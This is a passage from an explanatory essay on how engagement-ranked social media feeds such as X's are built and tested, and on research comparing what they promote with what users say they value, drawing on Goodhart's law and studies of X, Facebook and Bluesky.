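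An action's weight is a poor guide to how much it matters overall, because the score also depends on how likely the action is. If a typical post has a 4% chance of a like and a 0.05% chance that the user copies its link, the like contributes 0.02 to the score and the copied link 0.01, even though copying the link has 40 times the weight. Hutchinson, summarising a Business Insider article, treats the weights as points per action and describes the algorithm as focused mainly on driving shares, which doesn't follow from the weights.

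Viewing time has become more prominent since 2023. In 2023, Twitter apparently did not predict whether a user would pause on a tweet while scrolling. Narayanan welcomed this because people stare at things they would never choose to share. Twitter did predict whether a user would click into a conversation and stay for two minutes, which takes more intent. The August 2026 code gave each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004, so 125 seconds added as much as a like predicted with certainty. In October, Musk said X was developing models that would better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post. X had not explained how it would introduce the models or how much their predictions would count, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

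Mick reports that X had changed the August weights at least four times by early December 2026, when a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" had reached −55.72. X had also begun to label posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X says a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick thinks this rule is probably in force but could not confirm it, because one of the switches that control it is missing from the public code.

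Outsiders can read what X has published, but, as with that missing switch, they cannot check that its servers run the same code with the same settings. What the model has learned is also harder to inspect than a list of weights. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that any preference for particular kinds of content now lies in the trained model and cannot be found by reading the code. X has released a small trained version that people can run themselves, which is more than Twitter offered in 2023, but researchers still have to measure what the full system shows people to find out what it favours.

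### Facebook, YouTube and TikTok

Other large platforms have published much less about their formulas, so the evidence comes from company statements and leaks. In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends, but the announcement did not include the weights. In 2021 the Washington Post reported, from internal documents disclosed by the former employee Frances Haugen, that Facebook had begun in 2017 to count each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Facebook later lowered these weights, and in 2020 it cut the angry reaction's weight to zero.

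Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, thought Twitter's 2023 formula, in which replies were the most important signal, closely resembled Facebook's 2018 approach. Both companies presumably valued conversation and used replies and comments as a proxy for it, but arguments between strangers also produce many replies.

YouTube has changed its proxy more than once. The company says its recommendations at first favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded clickbait. In 2012 it switched to watch time, reasoning that people soon leave a video that does not deliver what its title promised. It later began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and trained a model to predict the ratings other viewers would give. The system now draws on both viewing behaviour and stated preferences, but YouTube has not published how much each counts.

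TikTok predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it, according to a December 2021 report cited in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

### How the feed produces its own training data

After the user scrolls through the feed, the system has a new set of labels, which it uses in two ways. The user's recent actions are an input to the model, so a burst of replies about cycling can change the next feed without any retraining. The change is not always immediate, because X may reuse a set of scored posts for up to three minutes. The platform also uses everyone's logged behaviour to update the model itself, which takes longer. In 2023 Twitter described its ranking model as "continuously trained on Tweet interactions".

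The logs cover only posts that the system chose to show, just as the furniture retailer had sales figures only for the applicants it hired. Suppose a user would reply to 8% of gardening posts and 6% of political ones, but the model has little data on this user and gardening, and predicts a reply rate of 3% for gardening posts. It fills the feed with political posts, and the user replies to 6% of them, as predicted. The system shows no gardening posts, so it collects no data that would correct the 3% estimate, and an engineer who checked the predictions against the logs would find them accurate.

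Overestimates of a user's interest tend to correct themselves. If the model overestimates the user's interest in politics, the feed shows political posts, the user ignores them, and retraining lowers the prediction. Retraining is therefore better at removing posts a user dislikes than at finding posts the user would have liked.

Platforms can reduce the problem by showing some posts that the model has little data on. X's August code could lift one post by a little-known author to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed if the author had fewer than 1,000 followers and the post had fewer than 1,000 views. By December the follower limit was 50,000, according to Mick, and X showed such posts only to people who read the language they were written in. One place in 35 gives new authors a chance, but it provides little information about any one user's neglected interests.

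A post's position in the feed also affects the logs. People are more likely to see a post near the top, so they reply to it more often. Unless engineers correct for this, the model will attribute some of the effect of position to the post itself, and an early advantage can grow. This is one reason why even a known change to the score has an unknown effect on the audience. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four, but Narayanan warned that their audience could have grown by more or less than that, depending on how users responded.

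### How companies choose between formulas

Platforms mostly choose the weights by experiment. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns some users to the current version of the feed and others to a new version, perhaps one with a higher weight on replies. After a few weeks, it compares the two groups on a measure such as time spent or the share of users who came back. If the new version does better, everyone gets it. According to Milli and colleagues, platforms use these tests to find the ranking algorithms that retain the most users.

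Twitter introduced its ranked feed partly on evidence of how users behaved. Randomised experiments at the company found that people spent more time on Twitter with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. On the blog of the machine learning library TensorFlow (2019), Twitter's engineers wrote that ranking led to more conversations and made people more likely to return, and that users were more satisfied in surveys.

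The feed's formula ranks posts by predicted engagement, and the company then uses tests to rank formulas by time spent or return visits, so it relies on a proxy at both levels. If time spent decides the test, the company will reject a feed that people would find more worthwhile on reflection but spend, say, 2% less time on. Over hundreds of tests, the company will keep the changes that raise the chosen measure, even if nobody working on the feed set out to maximise it.

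Return visits are probably a better measure than clicks, because people who find a feed a waste of time may eventually stop using it. Milli and colleagues expected that testing for retention would lead Twitter to favour posts that made people happier and less angry, but in their study the ranked feed made readers both happier and angrier. A short test can also miss slow changes. If people take six months to tire of a feed, a three-week test may record only the extra visits at the start.

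Companies can also survey users, but they have far more behavioural data, which makes small changes in behaviour easier to detect than small changes in satisfaction. Suppose a test compares two versions of a feed, with a million users in each group, and daily use averages 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 40. The standard error of the difference between the groups is 40 × √(2/1,000,000), or about 0.06 minutes, so the company can easily detect a gain of 20 seconds a day. If 2,000 people in each group also rate their satisfaction on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is about 0.03 points, and a real drop of 0.05 points would usually not be statistically significant. The team would see a clear gain in time spent and no significant change in satisfaction, and would probably launch the new version.

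## Why engagement departs from considered preferences

A company that keeps launching whichever feed raises time spent is assuming that time spent will continue to reflect what users want. The economist Charles Goodhart gave a reason to doubt this in 1975, when he remarked of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it. Strathern's version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is the one most people now know as Goodhart's law.

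### How a proxy comes apart from its target

Goodhart's law doesn't explain why the measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that often occur together: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional effect arises whenever a proxy is imperfect. Suppose a post's predicted engagement equals its worth to the reader plus a random error. The posts with the highest predicted engagement tend to be worth more, but they also tend to have a large positive error, caused for example by a headline that happens to draw clicks. If worth and error follow normal distributions with the same spread, posts that score four units above average are on average worth only two units more than the average post. Posts at the top of the feed are therefore worth less on average than their scores suggest, though still more than the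 rest.

An extremal failure occurs when optimisation leaves the range in which the proxy worked. Among people who use an app for between five and forty minutes a day, those who use it longer may well like it more. Someone who uses it for six hours may instead be lonely or unable to sleep. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation increases.

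In the causal variant, the designer's intervention weakens the link between the measure and what it is meant to track. People who enjoy a video often choose another, so the number of videos watched partly indicates enjoyment. If the platform turns on autoplay, the number rises for everyone, including people who have left the room, and it becomes a worse guide to enjoyment.

Adversarial failures come from people pursuing their own goals. Authors who learn that a feed rewards replies will write posts designed to get them, which is presumably why X began to label such posts. *CHASE* (2026) studies this problem using a fixed ranking system and outside agents that modify content to suit it.

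The damage a proxy does depends on how its errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also treat the proxy M as the sum of a post's worth G and an error independent of it, and examine how G changes as selection by M becomes stricter. If worth and errors are normally distributed, stricter selection keeps finding better posts. If worth has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, average worth rises and then levels off, so further optimisation neither helps nor harms. Stricter selection becomes harmful when the errors follow a power law, in which a few are enormous. Average worth then rises at first but falls back towards that of randomly chosen posts, because extreme scores mostly reflect extreme errors rather than worth.

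The paper's rule of thumb for the power-law case is that selecting fewer than the top 14% of posts can be counterproductive, even if worth and score have a correlation of 0.99 across all posts. Safely selecting the top 1%, roughly the share of its candidate pool that X shows, would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the worst posts also have the most extreme errors, the average worth of the selected posts can fall without limit. Viral posts make heavy-tailed errors plausible, but the paper proves these results for assumed distributions and does not estimate the errors of a real feed.

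### What happens to the qualities a proxy omits

A proxy can also perfectly measure some of the things people care about and leave out the rest, which is the case Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse. In the feed example described earlier, the proxy counts advertising revenue (A) and engagement quality (B) but omits diversity (C) and community well-being (D), and the squares of the four values cannot sum to more than 100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a platform that begins with a chronological or random ranking, when diversity and well-being are high. The table follows one possible path from such a start, with A and B at 1 and C and D at 7.

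| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | True value (A + B + C + D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early changes are real improvements. Because the limit applies to squares, raising A from 1 to 2 only requires lowering C from 7 to about 6.8. The last step, however, adds about 0.14 to the proxy and removes about 1.86 of true value. A + B rises in every row, so a company that tracks only that sum sees every step as progress.

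The general theorem covers any number of attributes. It assumes that true value rises with every attribute, that every attribute uses up some shared resource, and that the proxy rises with each attribute it includes but omits at least one. If optimisation of such a proxy converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. That level may be tolerable, as in the feed example, where the loss stops growing once C and D reach zero.

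Unlimited loss requires two further conditions. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to states that are either infeasible or low in true value. (Formally, for every number u, the feasible states with a true value of at least u must form a compact set.) Second, an attribute that the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, fully optimising the proxy brings true value to or below any given level, however low. This is true whichever optimisation method the system uses.

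Real feeds differ from the model in several ways. The model's optimiser never stops, whereas companies change their weights and sometimes reverse a launch. In the model, qualities left out of the proxy have no effect on it, but a real feed that wears people out may eventually lose users and revenue. If diversity brought in enough revenue, the best feed for revenue would keep some diversity. Once the model's limit is reached, any gain requires a loss elsewhere, so the model can't represent a better spam filter that improves the feed in all four respects.

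Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some changes to the set-up prevent the loss. A system that holds the omitted attributes constant cannot deplete them, but in the numerical example it cannot improve anything either, because C and D at 7 leave room only for A and B at 1. Changing the proxy over time works better. If the designers first optimise A + C while holding B and D constant, A and C both settle at 5. Doing the same with B + D then brings the total to 20. But the designers must then be able to measure diversity and well-being, which they left out because they were so hard to measure.

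### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Even precise measurements of engagement can mislead a platform about what users want if users are in conflict with themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues model such a user as two decision-makers, an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2. They treat system 2's preferences as what the user actually wants. Whenever an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app.

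The model has four parameters:

- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which the paper calls "moreishness".
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- v is the average value to system 2 of each item it still wants.
- W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.

System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that it would like to leave, but it has to wait for an item that does not appeal to system 1. The wait adds p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average, and each of them costs W. Therefore

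session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

With q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1, the user wants ten items on average and gains 5 from them. The table shows the effect of changing only p.

| p | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | +5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | +4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | +1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

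In the model, the session in the last row never happens. System 2 foresees that a visit would cost more than it gives, so the user stays away and session length drops from 15 to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". The user would gladly visit for ten items, but cannot count on leaving after ten, and so does better to quit outright. They observe that the people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the most engaged. (A user who misjudged the temptation and kept visiting would lose 4 each time.)

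Return visits are therefore a poor early warning of declining value. As p rises from 0 to 5/6, this user keeps coming back while the value of each visit falls from 5 to 0. In a varied population, some users would leave sooner, so return visits would fall more gradually, but those who stayed could still be getting much less value than before. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, accepts that higher retention should reflect greater welfare, but makes no precise welfare claims from its engagement results, because the same choices can have different welfare implications depending on the reasons for them.

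Longer sessions can also be better for the user. If p stays at 0.5 but the content is interesting for longer, system 2 wants 14 items instead of ten. The session again lasts 15 items, but its net value is 14 × 0.5 − 1 = 6. A platform that records only session length cannot distinguish this session from the worthless one of the same length.

Moreishness is not always bad for the user, since tempting posts may also be better. If a post's value v rises with its temptation p, so that v = 1.5 + p, the user's net value peaks at 9.7, when p is about 0.68 and sessions last 12 items. Sessions are longest, at 24 items, when p is about 0.93, but the user then gains nothing.

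Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. When the two goals favour different content, the more engaging content must either be more moreish or hold system 2's interest for longer while giving less value per item. An example of the latter is a long series of tutorials where one short video would have been enough.

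Not all psychology supports a split into two selves. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of sessions that people regret, treats self-control as a single calculation made in the moment, which weighs expected reward, effort and the alternatives a person gives up. This calculation can still go against someone's longer-term goals, so behaviour would remain an unreliable guide to those goals. But p would then depend on the situation as well as the content, because the same video may be harder to close at midnight than at noon.

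### Misaligned with whom?

On one view, the feed is fully aligned with the company's goals. The company wants revenue, which it earns by selling advertising, and the feed supplies the viewing time that advertising depends on. The failure on this view is one of incentives, because the company's interests conflict with its users' and the feed is built to serve the company's.

Kleinberg and colleagues regard this as the natural explanation but think the deeper problem is a failure of inference. The platform in their model means well but, like the party host, assumes that what people do shows what they want. They add that a well-meaning outsider who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed would make the same mistake with the same data.

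Lerman argues that when systems misjudge what people want, they are likely to err towards impulse, because fast emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more alike from person to person, which makes them easier to predict. A model scored on how well it predicts behaviour will therefore learn a great deal about such reactions. Recommender research also supported relying on behaviour. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), it had concluded that behavioural signals are more plentiful than ratings and avoid the ambiguity of rating scales.

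The numerical example shows why an inference failure and an incentive failure are hard to tell apart from outside. If a platform could vary only p, a greedy company would choose 5/6, and so would a kind one that measured happiness by session length. They would differ only after learning the net value, when the kind company would lower p and accept shorter sessions, while the greedy one would leave p unchanged. The most telling evidence about a real company is therefore how it responds when it learns that a change would help users but reduce revenue. Better measurement can fix an inference failure, but fixing an incentive failure also requires changing what the company gains from its choices.

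In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the "true value" is the designer's and includes advertising revenue, while users might count only quality, diversity and well-being. Along the path in the first table, the sum of those three peaks at about 15.8, when A and B are each about 3.2. As A and B rise from there to 5, the designer's total increases from 19 to 20 while the users' sum falls to 15, so a designer who measured everything perfectly would still go past the point that is best for users.

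### Which preferences count as a person's own

Both explanations assume that users have preferences more truly theirs than the ones they act on. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) defends a version of this idea using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires. A first-order desire is for something, such as another celebrity video. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as the wish not to be drawn to celebrity videos. On Frankfurt's account, people are true to themselves when they act on desires they endorse on reflection. Brown argues that feeds work against this by design, because they learn from signals that reveal little about second-order desires.

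The economist Amartya Sen made a similar objection to revealed preference in the 1970s. Someone who sees a smoker light a cigarette cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Brown applies the point to twelve seconds spent on a video and lists six possible explanations. For example, the viewer may want more videos like it, may have been caught by a flashy image and think the video a waste of time, may hate it, or may have looked away to talk to a spouse. Each explanation would justify a different next recommendation, but the viewing time is the same in every case.

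Some behaviour reveals considered preferences better than engagement does. In an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that Brown discusses, participants could set limits on their screen time that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Setting a limit is also a kind of revealed preference, but people make the choice in advance, when no particular video is tempting them.

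Brown accepts that people partly construct their preferences when a question prompts them, so not everyone has a finished set of considered preferences before they are asked. A lawyer may realise that she would rather be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law. If a survey question can have this effect, the question partly shapes the answer.

Asking people what they will like can still be useful. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) finds that users of the film site MovieLens are better than recommender systems at predicting how they will rate a film they have not yet seen. But the paper also cites evidence that the same person rates the same item differently on different occasions, and that showing people a predicted rating pulls their own rating towards it.

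Brown also thinks that feeds can help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House came to her own recognition that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. But users may guess wrongly why they see something. A feed might show someone the same kind of content because of the neighbourhood they live in, and they could mistake this for a discovery about their character. Brown therefore wants recommenders to show users why they are seeing an item.

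### Users who try to steer the feed

People who dislike what a feed infers about them can change the behaviour it learns from. In an online experiment, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found that participants altered their behaviour when they believed this would improve their recommendations. Some survey respondents said they did this on the platforms they use to help the algorithm, and others to hide information from it. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes tactics such as withholding likes, tapping "not interested", searching for new topics, and ignoring posts the user likes.

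*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines how much foresight users need to steer an algorithm towards what they actually prefer. In its model, a user's system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, system 1 determines for how long, and the algorithm maximises total engagement. In one example, a listener wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to the listener and the singer's songs 8, but the songs hold the listener twice as long. If the listener engages with both, the algorithm will favour the songs, even though the listener values calm music more.

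If enough other users push the algorithm towards the singer, this listener can redirect it only by refusing the songs, which means giving up 8 each time for the sake of later rewards. The sacrifice is worthwhile only for someone who looks far enough ahead, and the critical horizon is

10 / (10 − 8) = 5 interactions

By their own reckoning, listeners with a shorter horizon do better by giving in, and the algorithm keeps playing the singer. If the songs were worth 9, the critical horizon would be ten interactions. The burden is heaviest for shortsighted people, who are also the most likely to want help.

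Users can steer the algorithm more easily if they have a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest. If pressing the button reduces the listener's utility by 1, the critical horizon in the example falls from 5 interactions to 3.5, because the listener can signal disinterest without refusing every song. This result assumes that the algorithm has correct information about users' strategies and interprets the click correctly. A real button is useful only if the platform gives it enough weight.

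Groups of users can also steer an algorithm. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), users jointly give high ratings to content that they would otherwise have rated zero. If the platform's only goal is to maximise the sum of ratings, it has no reason to resist, because the campaign raises that sum. But steering makes behaviour harder to interpret, since a user who withholds a like may have enjoyed the post but not wanted to see more like it.

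### Feeds that change the preferences they measure

In the models so far, the feed learns about preferences that stay fixed. A feed can also change those preferences, which leads to a different kind of error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a user whose current preference is a weighted average of a fixed underlying preference and everything the feed has shown. In their scenario, designers choose an algorithm using a test that underestimates the feed's influence. The first five recommendations make up 9% of the user's current preference in the test, but half in the simulated deployment.

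El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 candidate algorithms at random. Test scores and deployment scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the algorithm with the best test score, 61,099, scored only 986 in deployment, while the best available algorithm scored 56,539. The formula for the deployment score rewards content close to the user's current preference, even after the feed has changed that preference. The simulation therefore does not count the change itself as a harm, and the whole loss comes from misjudging how large the change is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show how tests on fixed records of past behaviour can miss the problem.

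A feed can also succeed by changing what its users want, if their new preferences count as much as the original ones. Someone who starts out wanting long documentaries may want short clips after a year of watching them, and the feed will then match that preference well. Whether this person is better off depends on which preferences count, and a later survey would record only the new ones.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system can shift a person's preferences, instead of choosing between the old and new ones. The designer estimates how the person's preferences would have developed under a baseline system, measures how far the actual system moves them from that path, and caps both the total shift and the shift at each step. This allows for ordinary change, such as slowly coming to like jazz. The baseline is hard to choose because even a chronological feed shapes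 people's tastes, and the right choice depends, according to the paper, on culture and on a person's stage of development.

Users may protect themselves by deliberately ignoring some recommendations. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) identifies conditions in which such users end up better off than passive ones, even though they consume less content. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the idea to recommenders that also draw on a user's social network. Both papers use mathematical models, so they show when ignoring recommendations would benefit users, but not how many users do it.

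Engagement can rise because a recommender has learned more about its users, even if their tastes have not changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary campaign, intended to benefit users, changed what they saw. Their responses gave the recommender new evidence, and after the campaign it settled on a new policy with higher engagement. The paper attributes the rise to better matching between content and users, as might happen when a feed shows someone gardening posts for the first time and they respond well. It leaves open whether users were better off. A rise in engagement after new exposure is therefore weak evidence that a feed has changed people's tastes, unless researchers also measured what those people wanted beforehand.

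## What ranked feeds select, compared with what users say they want

Several research teams have compared posts from ranked and chronological feeds with users' stated preferences or values. Most of the evidence concerns Americans and political posts on X and Bluesky.

### Judging both feeds tweet by tweet

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension. It hid the page while it copied the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed, as a chronological feed would show them. They left out advertisements.

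Participants then judged both sets of tweets in random order. For each tweet, they rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. For political tweets, they also rated the political leaning, any hostility towards the other side, and whether the tweet had changed their view of people on the left and right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, answering yes, no or indifferent. The study covers 1,730 pairs of feeds, including repeat participation by some people.

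Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one accounts for whom people choose to follow. Someone who follows angry commentators will see angry tweets in either feed. But this person may also prefer the commentators' angriest tweets, and a ranked feed that picked those out would be doing what the user wants. The last survey question tests this.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
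|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 SD |
| Anxiety expressed by authors | +0.23 SD |
| Sadness expressed by authors | +0.22 SD |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Partisanship (distance from the political centre) | +0.24 SD |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 SD |
| Readers' view of the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Readers' view of their own side | +0.08 SD |
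| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 SD |

One SD in this table is the standard deviation, across participants, of each person's average rating of their chronological tweets, as Milli and colleagues explain in their supplement. If those averages are normally distributed, the average person's ranked feed was about as angry as the chronological feed of someone at the 68th percentile for anger. For how much people wanted to see the tweets, the equivalent is only the 52nd percentile. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both feeds, so the tweets that ranking added differed from those it removed by about 30% more than the differences in the table.

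The hostility score counted every non-political tweet as zero, so it could rise because the ranked feed contained more political tweets or because those tweets were more hostile. Among political tweets alone, authors' anger was 0.75 SD higher in the ranked feed and readers' anger was 0.37 SD higher, so the algorithm selected angrier political tweets, whether or not it also selected more of them.

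Users rated the political tweets in the ranked feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. They rated the ranked feed slightly higher overall, so it presumably did better on other subjects.

Usage favoured ranking much more clearly than the survey did. From 2016, Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed, and they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day, according to a 2022 paper cited in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). When Facebook and Instagram tested partly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. These percentages cannot be converted into the survey's units, but a company that looked only at usage would consider ranking a large success, while the survey found a very small gain overall and a loss on politics.

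Rating twenty tweets one by one is unlike ordinary scrolling, in which a few memorable posts may matter more than the average. Readers' own politics may also lead them to misjudge an author's mood. Milli and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, and the results were similar.

### A feed built from the survey answers

The researchers also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. For each person, they scored roughly twenty tweets 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept the ten with the highest scores. The selected tweets were happier than those in Twitter's ranked feed, and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile.

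However, almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility fell because the feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The simulated and ranked feeds did not differ significantly in their effect on readers' views of either side. People who choose their own political posts may therefore get a calmer feed that contains less disagreement.

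An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found the reverse for race and religion. Engagement ranking showed people more content from their own group, and ranking by stated preferences reduced this. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly by deliberate choice, whereas Agan and colleagues treated favouring one's own group as an automatic reaction.

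The political result may also be partly due to the small pool. Engagement ranking had selected about half of the tweets, so the pool may have contained few polite tweets from the other side. Ties also affected the result, because people could give only three answers. The main simulation broke ties at random. When the researchers instead broke them in favor of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing readers more of their own side.

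### Personal values and replies on X

A feed could also be judged against a person's broader values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied 715 American X users in September and October 2024 for *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). Participants reported how much they cared about 19 values from a widely used psychological scale, including tradition, caring and the protection of nature. A browser extension collected posts from their ranked "For You" feed and from their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that each post expressed.

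The researchers then estimated which values, when expressed in a followed account's post, made the post more likely to appear in "For You". X favoured posts that expressed the values of obedience to rules, societal security, and tradition. It was less likely to show posts about caring, dependability, concern for all people, or nature.

Epstein and colleagues used rank correlations to compare these results with people's own values. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

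| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| What X promoted from those accounts | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| What users believed X promoted | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but X's selection from those accounts ran slightly against those values, with an overall correlation of −0.15. With 19 values, this means that a value's rank for a person typically differed by 8.3 places from its rank in what X promoted. The typical difference would be 7.7 places for two unrelated rankings, and it was 6.5 for posts from followed accounts. (These are root-mean-square differences, ignoring ties.) X's selection therefore matched people's values only slightly worse than one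 that ignored them, but much worse than the users' own choice of accounts did.

The paper describes a single promotion figure for each value, which suggests that it compared every participant's values with the same ranking. If so, the negative correlation means that X tended to promote values that many participants ranked low. Most people in such surveys rank caring near the top, so a feed that demotes posts about caring will conflict with most people's values. This is a different problem from misjudging what each user values. The correlation is also less direct evidence of what users want than their answers about particular posts, because people may want to see posts that express values they don't share, for example to follow the news.

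Replies could explain the mismatch. The posts people liked and reposted fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that conflicted with their values. Because X's formula gave predicted replies much more weight than predicted likes, a Democrat who argued with a post might see more posts like it and argue with those too.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The personal engagement data consist of 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. According to the paper, 6.8% of these were replies, which would be about 65, divided between the parties. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* goes further than the data in saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts made up over 90% of the recorded engagement, and both matched people's values fairly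 well.

The difference between the parties could also come from other users' behaviour. Across the platform, the posts that attracted the most engagement fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A replication also found a party difference, with correlations of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. This makes the difference more credible, but Epstein and colleagues say the role of replies still needs a causal test.

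After the paper came out, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to people seeing posts designed to enrage them, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier said X had since given this prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts. By Bier's own account, this reduced such content by an order of magnitude. The August code described earlier adds 15 points to the reply weight when user and author follow each other, so "15x" may refer to those points.

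### Three feeds on Bluesky

In both studies of X, people had been using feeds that the company controlled. William Brady and colleagues were able to assign people to feeds at random on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the experiment, which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. The participants were 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans, and each used one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election:

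- an engagement-ranked feed that imitated those of X and Meta
- a chronological feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which reduced the influence of extreme users, partly by ranking very frequent posters lower.

Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-ranked feed showed the largest increases in moral outrage and political content, about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article from Brady's business school, reports a 57.3% increase in political posts after the election, so the figure of nearly 80% may apply only to outrage. Nearly a quarter of the Bluesky posts the researchers analysed were political. If a chronological feed had the same share, a 57.3% increase would make about 39% of the ranked feed political.

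People with the engagement-ranked feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They became worse at judging how acceptable others found toxic posts, but the two accounts disagree about the direction of the error. Kellogg Insight reports that users thought their network less tolerant of toxicity than it was, perhaps because they saw so many people objecting to it. Northwestern instead quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts. But the Northwestern article also calls the direction unexpected, which fits Kellogg Insight's version better, because Brady had earlier suggested that seeing more extreme posts would make them seem more accepted.

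Although the engagement-ranked feed changed what people saw, it did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone in the study engaged with the toxic or emotionally charged posts. According to Kellogg Insight, small groups produce most of the extreme content and most of the reactions to it. A ranking based on the whole community's reactions then spreads these posts to everyone. On this account, a feed can depart from what most users want even if no user's impulses conflict with their considered preferences, because the ranking treats a very active minority's reactions as a sign of what interests everyone.

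The feed that limited extreme users showed less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-ranked one, and its users judged toxic posts more accurately. After the election they also reported enjoying Bluesky more. It is less clear which feature of the feed was responsible. Kellogg Insight says the feed reduced the prominence of certain accounts without judging content. Northwestern adds that it was designed to make toxic posts less likely and constructive dialogue more likely. If the ranking used toxicity directly, a fall in toxicity would be unsurprising, and it would be more interesting that people still enjoyed the feed.

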